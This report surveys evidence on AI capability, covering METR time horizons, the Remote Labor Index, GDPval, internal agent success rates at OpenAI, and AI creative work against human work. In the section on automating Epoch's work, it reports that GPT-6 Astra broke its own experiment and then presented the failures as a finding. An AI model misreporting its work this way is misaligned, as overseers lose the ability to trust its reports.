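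Time horizons can make progress look steady or explosive, depending on the scale. On the January task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before it, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little more than one doubling among many, and progress looks steady.

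Lewis suggests that the exponential trend in horizons may come from how long people take on harder problems. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a problem's difficulty, an AI whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's results fit this idea. They calculated an ability score for each AI in log-odds units, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons.

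For many practical questions, however, a natural scale isn't necessary. If an employer wants to know when AI will complete month-long tasks, the date is the same whatever units the graph uses. The units do affect predictions of that date, because a line that is straight on one scale will bend on another. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI could change for tasks longer than the current ones. Difficulty might barely rise with length, as it does between two and 30 minutes, or it might rise unusually fast.

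Another reply is that working time has economic value, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be about twice as useful. Lewis sees some merit in this, but notes that measured gains in programmers' productivity have followed time horizons only loosely. Lewis adds that early thermometers had a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently. Scientists solved it by improving their instruments and theories together, and AI researchers might eventually do the same.

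Converting one scale into another is still risky. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies. The index implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. But in METR's own tests in November, the horizon was at most 27 hours at 50% success, which would mean roughly five to nine hours at 80%. The conversion therefore probably exaggerated the gap by a factor of three to five. After correcting for that, horizons on METR's tasks would still be about 25 to 45 times as long as those on OpenAI's real research work.

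## How far test results carry over to real work

Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and a fixed way to score the answer, while paid work often has neither. Some researchers have therefore given AI agents projects that clients once paid for, and a few companies have published figures on how often agents finish the tasks that employees give them. Agents do much worse on this work than on most benchmarks, but they are improving quickly.

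### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects, such as re-creating a ring as a 3D model or animating an advertisement. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it by buying past work from experienced Upwork freelancers, for an average of $41 a project, and adding some projects from elsewhere (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The work originally took an average of 28.9 hours and was priced at an average of $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

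An agent receives the brief and the files and has to finish the project alone. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried grading with detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

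The evaluators agree with one another more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent completed six projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 38, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

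| Model or agent | Projects completed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

Because the test covered only 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 21%, still far above the starting point. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the best rate today is probably higher.

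Part of the rise may come from giving the agents more time and better tools. The first agents had one hour per project and little professional software. The newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 applications and, when they needed it, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent also reviewed each draft as a demanding client would. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

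However, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents but still scored only about 4%. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 worked under the same conditions apart from the spending limit, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Better models therefore probably explain most of the rise.

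At these success rates, AI would not save most clients money. If every Fable 5 attempt used the full $150 limit, each accepted project would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average price of a professional's work. The real cost is lower because many attempts finish below the limit, but someone would also have to separate the 38 good results from the 202 bad ones.

Flaws in AI work can be difficult to spot. One project asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted the work.

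AI judges miss such problems too. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that inspects both sets of files, and adjusted its strictness until the overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The same judge then passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

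The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare models. But a company that relied on such a judge to measure its automation rate could overstate the rate two- or threefold. Faults in newer models' work are probably harder to notice, which is a problem for human managers too.

Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with other people, work whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which is hard to assess in a web browser. These exclusions make the test easier in one way, since agents never have to find out what a client wants, but harder in another, since agents get relatively little of the coding and writing they do best. The automation rate therefore doesn't estimate how much of all remote work AI can do.

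Agents did no worse on longer projects and, if anything, did slightly better, although time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or play-testing a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly.

This means a 27-hour time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to whether AI can do a 27-hour design project. Length could still matter within a single field, since long animation projects could be harder than short ones even if the longest projects overall happen to be in fields that suit AI.

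### Office documents

In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval. Experts preferred its work to a professional's in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in another 14%. At the time, the best automation rate on a benchmark of freelance projects was about 4%. Brand and Burnham compare these two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor.

| Benchmark | Work | Average human time | Who judges | Best score, February 2026 |
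|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | 29 hours | People, against a professional's work | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI, against a list of facts | 30% |
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 7 hours | People, against a professional's work | 74% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use fairly similar standards, since in both, people compare the AI's work with a professional's. The type of work probably explains more of the gap between their results. A typical GDPval task is to write a report or fill in a spreadsheet, and AI is much better with text than with video or 3D models.

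GDPval's tasks are also tidier than office work. Experts invented them and made sure all the necessary information was in the instructions, in the attached files or available through a web search. About 5% of the tasks ask for an analysis of a period that is now in the past, which gives models an accidental advantage because they can look up what happened.

APEX-Agents is closer to messy office work because it puts each task among duplicate files, half-finished work and documents about unrelated clients. Its tasks take people less time than those in the other two tests, but the best model completed only 30% of them. Mercor used AI to help make the tasks harder for models, so the score may understate how well agents would do on ordinary banking or legal work. The agents also had to manage 79 separate tools, which may have lowered their scores.

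The human judges may also care more about layout, and less about correct figures, than a paying customer would. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher on all three benchmarks to be more useful, but mostly for isolated tasks. They think that even if AI mastered those tasks, people would keep their jobs and spend more time delegating and checking.

### Agents in daily use

Programmers' impressions are a poor guide to how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and it randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The result applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with tools that are now badly out of date.

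METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. Many developers had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped a lot on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger. Better agents make this kind of trial harder to run, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

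In November 2026 METR tested models on judgement tasks from AI research. One task was to design new AI evaluations, which METR does itself, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

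These results support the claim that AI is weaker at judgement tasks, but they do not show how much weaker. Staff at a single organisation decided which evaluations were useful, and a design that was nearly good enough would have received no credit.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives detailed figures on coding agents used by researchers inside a company. An AI system classified the tasks the researchers had given the agents, and estimated how long each would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

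In November OpenAI reported how often agents finished without human intervention, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures exaggerate the improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they became more ambitious. The September report found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, which makes an understatement more likely. However, an AI decided which tasks had succeeded, and its grading may have inflated the figures. The Center for AI Safety's judge became too generous as models improved.

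Success also depended on the type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code to run models for users. Programmers can test code, so a task that is easy to check can still be hard for an agent.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this description with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, because it can ask the people directing it for help.

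An agent that often needs help can still be very valuable to an expert. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. The choice was hypothetical, and OpenAI sells such agents, but by October its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices.

### Whether benchmarks exaggerate by 30 times or more

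Naam argues that company data contradict forecasts based on time horizons. Comparing the same models in both settings, Naam estimates that benchmark horizons for tasks AI completes 80% of the time are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Using the best model from any developer instead raises the gaps to 133 times for OpenAI and 177 times for Google, and puts Google's internal horizon at about nine minutes.

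The errors in human times that ErnestScribbler examined are far too small to explain gaps this large. But the two kinds of horizon might differ for several reasons even if agents were equally good at both kinds of work.

One reason is the choice of tasks. METR needs tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, and Naam agrees that this favours clear-cut work. METR also times people who are new to a project, so its human times may be longer than those for company tasks. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced employee who needs a third of the time, that alone would make its horizon a third as long.

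Some of the tasks given to agents may also be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to a file or the request makes no sense. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85). If its success rate falls with task length about as steeply as GPT-5's does on METR's tasks, its measured 80% horizon drops to less than a fifth of what it would otherwise be, while its 50% horizon drops by only about a third. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon.

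A fair comparison would count how often skilled people fail at the same requests. Dropping all these tasks would be wrong, because good employees are valued partly for noticing when a request makes no sense and asking about it. But these tasks could account for a large part of the gap at 80% success.

Anthropic's agents may be better than OpenAI's and Google's. That would help explain why the gap is 133 times for the best model but only 33 times for OpenAI's own models, though it would not explain the 33-times gap itself. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic's agents do on the company's real tasks because it has not released comparable data.

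Finally, a ratio of horizons can exaggerate a difference in difficulty. Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google, about 12 and 9 minutes, both fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's length hardly affects its difficulty for AI. If company tasks follow the same pattern, much of the gap reflects almost no difference in ability.

### How fast the gap is growing

The gap is much smaller at 50% success than at 80%. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, using the middle of each group (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives estimates of both horizons.

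| Success rate without help | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure for 80% success is close to Naam's 12 minutes. METR's 27 hours for the best public model at 50% success is about 12 times as long as OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and the ratio rises to roughly 18 to 32 at 80%. The 80% figures are less reliable because agents scored far below 80% in both groups, so the curve has to extend well beyond the data.

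Naam also says that the gap is widening every month. OpenAI's figures at 80% success fit this claim. OpenAI's horizon grew by about 30% in seven months, while a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost fourfold in that time. At 50% success, OpenAI's horizon doubled about every five months, so the gap grew by a factor of only about 1.5.

For forecasts, the growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, a 12-fold gap means a delay of about 13 months. If they double every five months, closing the same gap takes about 18 months, and by then benchmark horizons will have moved further ahead. Someone who expects AI to match skilled people within a few years can accept a 12-fold gap and add a year or so to the forecast. Slow growth at high success rates would be a much more serious objection, because employers usually want work they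 can rely on.

The freelance projects also suggest that scores can rise quickly even while they are low. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best automation rate rose by about 0.22 a month in log-odds, compared with 0.27 for FrontierMath in 2025. Nine more months at 0.22 a month would take the automation rate from 16% to about 58%. This forecast is weak because it uses only two results, and the agents' working conditions changed between them.

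### Why usefulness can jump

AI can improve for years without producing anything an employer would accept, and then become useful quite suddenly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on five kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they use for human colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes.

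Some of the mistakes were serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information.

The 65% score excludes making basic charts. Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates the task. If they keep removing tasks that AI can do, the average score could stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

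Simple arithmetic helps explain why meeting 65% of requirements can produce no acceptable work, and why this can change quickly. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and the client insists on all of them. If the AI has the same independent chance of meeting each one, these are the results:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Projects that meet all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 83% | 2% |
| 91% | 15% |
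| 96% | 44% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Improving from 65% to 83% makes almost no difference to the client, while improving from 91% to 96% almost triples the number of acceptable projects. The rows for 83% and 91% are close to the October 2025 and July 2026 results on the freelance projects. On this model, cutting the agents' error rate by about half was enough to raise their automation rate sixfold. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same projects, so the real change should be less sudden.

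The time spent checking creates another threshold. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes two, and the person has to redo every failed job from scratch.

| AI success rate | Average human time per job |
|---|---|
| 16% | 10.4 hours |
| 50% | 7 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 2.1 hours |

At a 16% success rate, using AI wastes time. Raising the rate from 90% to 99% saves little more time because the person still spends two hours checking each job. But if an employer responds to a 99% success rate by checking only one job in ten, the average time a person spends per job falls to about 12 minutes. An employer can make that change immediately, though about one customer in a hundred will then receive bad work. In practice, people can often repair a failed attempt, so AI may start to save time at a lower success rate than in this example.

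Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will cause a similar jump for whole jobs. Many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, but they release new features only moderately faster and still need people. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential, such as deciding what needs doing and noticing when the plan has changed. The freelance projects, GDPval and OpenAI's figures provide little evidence about that work, because in each a person had already decided what the task was.

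## Whether AI matches skilled people in creative work

Agents still fail most of the design and video projects in the Remote Labor Index, yet in blind tests people often like AI's poems, pictures and short prose at least as much as work by professionals. Both results can be right because the evaluations use different standards. A test can measure whether people can tell AI work from human work, which they prefer when they don't know who made it, or whether experts would accept the AI work as professional. Creative workers also have to keep producing work that differs from piece to piece and from everyone else's, which no test of single pieces can measure.

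### Telling AI work from human work

In late 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, posted 50 pictures and asked readers which ones people had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median person got 60% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The 24 human works were well regarded and ranged from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustrations. People who make AI art had submitted the other 26, so the test reflects AI pictures chosen by practised users rather than the results of typical requests.

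Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, took the first five poems that ChatGPT wrote in the style of each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, without picking the best. They mixed these with real poems and asked 1,634 readers to tell which were which. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though the model was GPT-3.5, which was out of date when the study appeared. ChatGPT rhymed 89% of its poems throughout, compared with 40% for the poets. Most of the readers rarely read poetry. Porter and Machery think these readers found ChatGPT's poems easier to follow but expected AI to write badly, so they took their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author.

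Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with the pictures. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time.

In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues gave 308 listeners pairs of songs, one by an independent artist and one from the AI generator Suno. When the songs were paired at random, listeners who picked one as the AI's were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were very similar, they were right 66% of the time. These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. None of those answers was correct, so only about a third of all answers were. The Suno songs date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably harder to spot.

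*AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, from the streaming service Deezer, reports that 97% of people could not tell AI music from human music in a test with two AI songs and one real one. The survey covered 9,000 adults in eight countries (Deezer, 2025). If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, someone guessing would pass one time in eight. A 3% pass rate would then be worse than guessing, which would mean that these particular songs misled people. Three songs are too few to show how listeners would do with others, however many people take the test.

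### What readers like and what experts like

In a second experiment, Porter and Machery asked 696 people to rate ten poems on a seven-point scale. Participants rated ChatGPT's five poems about one point higher for overall quality than the five by famous poets, and each of ChatGPT's poems scored higher than all of the poets'. Originality was the only one of 14 qualities on which ChatGPT's poems had no clear advantage. Telling people that AI had written a poem lowered its rating by about 0.8 points compared with telling them that a poet had.

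Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, says these poems are bad. The ratings don't contradict this. People who seldom read poetry may enjoy an easy rhyme more than difficult verse, but their enjoyment is poor evidence of how well ChatGPT writes by the standards of people who know poetry.

In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto found that people liked AI images more than a selection of human art. In Alexander's test, even the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, close to the 52% expected if they had chosen at random.

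The most careful comparison of ordinary and expert readers is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025). They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages blind. No writer judged their own passages.

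In the first round, the models received only the instructions that the writers were given. In the second, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

| Judges and AI model | Chose AI as better written | Chose AI as closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, ordinary models | 27% | 29% |
| General readers, ordinary models | 57% | 51% |
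| Expert writers, fine-tuned model | 58% | 74% |
| General readers, fine-tuned model | 70% | 80% |

The percentages for ordinary models come from converting the paper's odds ratios. The experts initially chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this preference as six- to eightfold because their ratio divides the odds of choosing AI by the odds of choosing the person, which squares the preference.

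Fine-tuning worked partly by removing clichés, which the experts disliked and general readers mostly did not mind. A commercial AI detector caught 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. *Fabula* (2026) lists other faults that writers have found in AI prose, including a lack of subtext and predictable, moralising endings.

The experts' change of mind is impressive, but their 58% preference on quality could plausibly be as low as 52%. The task also suited AI in some ways. Everyone received a detailed description of what should happen in the passage, so nobody had to invent a story. The fine-tuned model had trained on everything an author had published, while the writers got 20 sample passages. AI also beat skilled writers who were imitating Han Kang for a page, which doesn't show that it could beat Han Kang herself.

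The general readers' votes also warrant some caution, because these readers barely agreed with one another about which passage was better written. Their 57% and 70% figures average very different tastes.

The models in this test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all date from 2024. In a New York Times quiz discussed by FlowingData (2026), 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred passages by Claude Opus 4.5 to human ones. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, Claude had seen each human passage and written its own version, and readers split evenly between the passage from the novel *Blood Meridian* and Claude's version. The quiz shows that a newer model can please newspaper readers without fine-tuning on one author, but not whether experts would still reject such a model's prose.

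The image and music tests also relied mostly on ordinary viewers and listeners, whose votes are a poor guide to what an art director would accept. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's graphic design task come closest to measuring that, and their results are less favorable to AI.

### Why AI's stories resemble one another

AI can improve individual stories while making them less varied as a group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the biggest gains among the less creative writers. But the stories were more alike than those by writers who had no AI help.

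Models from 2026 have the same problem when they write the whole story. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared short stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with stories by amateur writers on Reddit, all written from the same 44 prompts. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was by AI and the other two were by a different model and a person, human judges chose the other model's story 91% of the time.

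Some sameness within a single model is expected, since one person who answered the same prompt twice would probably repeat some ideas too. The similarity between different models matters more, because a publisher could not avoid it by switching models. Asking models to avoid certain content or making their output more random barely helped.

AI stories also tended to resemble human stories more than human stories resembled one another. An average works the same way: people's heights usually differ more from one another than from the average height. If AI writes stories near the middle of what people write, a reader may like any one of them very much, but an editor who reads five hundred will notice that they are alike.

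Newer models from different companies may be giving more similar answers to creative prompts. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave two sets of creative prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between answers from different companies' models, where zero means no measured difference in meaning. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

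Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, which goes further than their data. They did not compare the answers with people's, and models that settle on similar lengths and layouts might score as more alike without having fewer ideas. Still, the results give no sign that answers become more varied simply because the models get better. This sameness is mainly a problem for people who need many pieces, such as enough to fill a magazine, and hardly affects someone who wants one birthday poem.

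### Alexander's bet on image generators

In June 2022 Alexander made a prediction about creative AI, with a deadline, fixed prompts and an agreed judge. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which had just come out, usually drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox in lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. A commenter called Vitor argued that fixing this would require an internal model of the world, and bet Alexander $100.

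They chose five prompts, including the astronaut, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a raven with a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced an image that was right in every detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* records how successive models did.

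| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | The same images | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the agreed judge |

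Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). Readers objected that the pictures were not quite right, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked its staff to check them. Surge AI's staff accepted the cat but rejected the llama, because its tail had no clear bell, and the farmer, because his basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for the bet's deadline.

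Forecasters were also too early. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people collectively gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, Surge AI's chief executive, during 2023, but none did. ChatGPT 4o later passed all five prompts on its first attempts, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

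The first-attempt result is much stronger than the bet required. A model that draws a scene correctly only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries, so a narrow win could have come from a model that usually failed. In the false start, Alexander counted three successes where people with no stake in the bet saw one, though his general view of AI progress was sound.

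In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus grants that Alexander won but disputes that AI has mastered the underlying skill of building a whole from its parts. Alexander's extra test gives Marcus some support. ChatGPT 4o got details wrong when asked to draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. Alexander expects models to manage such scenes once they can draw a part, check it against the request and carry on. But Vitor was clearly wrong to predict failure on the five simpler prompts.

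The bet tested whether a picture followed instructions, which anyone can check by looking for the bell, but an illustrator also has to make a picture that someone wants.

### Uploads, listeners and pay

Deezer's figures show how far the supply of creative work can exceed demand. Early in 2025, Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. The number rose to over 50,000 (34% of all new tracks) that November and about 75,000 (44%) in April 2026. By July it was nearly 90,000, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In October, Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations.

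Few people listen to AI tracks, which account for only 1–3% of Deezer's streams, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Real listening is even lower, because Deezer (2026) classed up to 85% of the streams on AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, real listening to AI music is about 0.3% of all streams.

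This is weaker evidence about quality than it looks, because Deezer does not recommend AI tracks, so listeners have to find them some other way. The comparison is also between new uploads and listening to all the music on the service, including decades of hits, and most new songs by unknown artists get few plays too. Comparing AI tracks with other new tracks by unknown artists would be fairer. On Spotify, some people have gained millions of streams for AI-generated bands without telling listeners how they made the music.

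Many people have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, while Deezer's own data suggested that 57% of people did have some. AI music could still be a tiny share of listening. If 2% of the tracks people save are AI-made, someone with 50 saved tracks has a 64% chance of having at least one. Deezer sells its AI detector to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to publicise how easily people are fooled.

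Streaming figures also leave out work that never reaches a streaming service. When a company uses AI instead of a composer for the music in a training video, the composer's loss does not show up in data on what listeners choose. Neither does the loss when a client uses AI for a routine translation or a picture for a leaflet. Illustrators and translators could therefore lose commissions before AI matches them, if clients will accept worse work that costs almost nothing.

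Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate that their expert writers would earn $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript, while fine-tuning a model and generating that much raw text costs a median of $81. But the raw text isn't publishable, and a professional would still have to turn it into a book. If that took half as long as writing one, at the same rate of pay, the total would be about $12,600. The publisher would save about half the cost, compared with 99.7% for the raw text alone.

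In a copyright case against Meta, a judge suggested that AI books would do little harm to a writer as established as Agatha Christie but could crowd out newcomers. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree, because readers in their test preferred AI imitations even of very distinctive authors. The judge's guess about established writers seems better, because those readers judged passages without names on them, and people buy a famous writer's next book partly because of the name.

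### From a passage to a book

A 90,000-word novel is as long as 200 of the passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' test. Any two passages of that length in the novel can contradict each other, so the writer must keep 19,900 pairs consistent, a problem that doesn't arise with a single passage. Someone who reads only one page also can't tell whether the ending works or whether the same image turns up in every chapter. In a film, faces, voices and rooms must also match from one shot to the next.

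Commissioned work usually involves revisions as well, which none of the blind tests included. A client who asks an illustrator to make a fox look less smug expects the rest of the picture to stay the same, and may not be able to explain what "less smug" means until they see the second draft.

Testing whole books is hard. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) used AI-written books averaging 49,000 words, but the human judges read only five passages from each of ten books. Their agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

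People who expect AI to match novelists soon reply that models are improving at length and revision, as they are at everything else. Chakrabarty and colleagues think models will eventually manage long fiction, and point out that people also write novels in pieces and revise them. AI can already produce a book from short passages when a person steers it, and some companies sell tools for this. Researchers are also working on systems that need less help. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) compares systems that write stories of 20 and 100 pages, and *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes an agent that records the state of the story as it writes a whole book.

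AI has made uneven progress in creative work. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (September 2026) prompted models one chapter at a time, even for four-chapter stories of under 10,000 words, because many models, especially open ones, struggle with length. The scores for the two story-writing systems came entirely or mainly from AI judges. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 100 human stories with 100 AI stories and found that no automatic score, including those from AI judges, was a reliable substitute for human opinion.

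AI judges are probably more useful for faults that can be checked than for matters of taste. Developers can find out whether a dead character reappears in chapter nine, and train models to avoid such mistakes. Software can also check that only the fox's expression has changed between two drafts. It still takes judgement to decide whether the book is moving or the client is happy with the fox. Long AI fiction is therefore likely to become consistent some time before it becomes good. How long it takes to become good depends on whether models can learn from readers' opinions as well as they have learned from checkable answers.

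## How to tell a staged demonstration from a lasting ability

Practised users made the AI pictures in Scott Alexander's test and chose which ones to submit. Companies also choose what to show when they demonstrate a new system. They may pick a task that suits it, show the best of many attempts, hide human help, edit out delays and failures, or set up unusually easy conditions.

### How selection flatters a weak system

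If a system succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A presenter who makes 20 attempts has about an 88% chance of getting at least one success to film.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 | In 20 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 40% | 92% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

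A film of one success is poor evidence of reliability. Given 20 attempts, a system that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once, but a system that works 10% of the time is nearly as likely to do so. A single attempt that the presenter announces in advance is much more informative, because the better system is nine times as likely to succeed.

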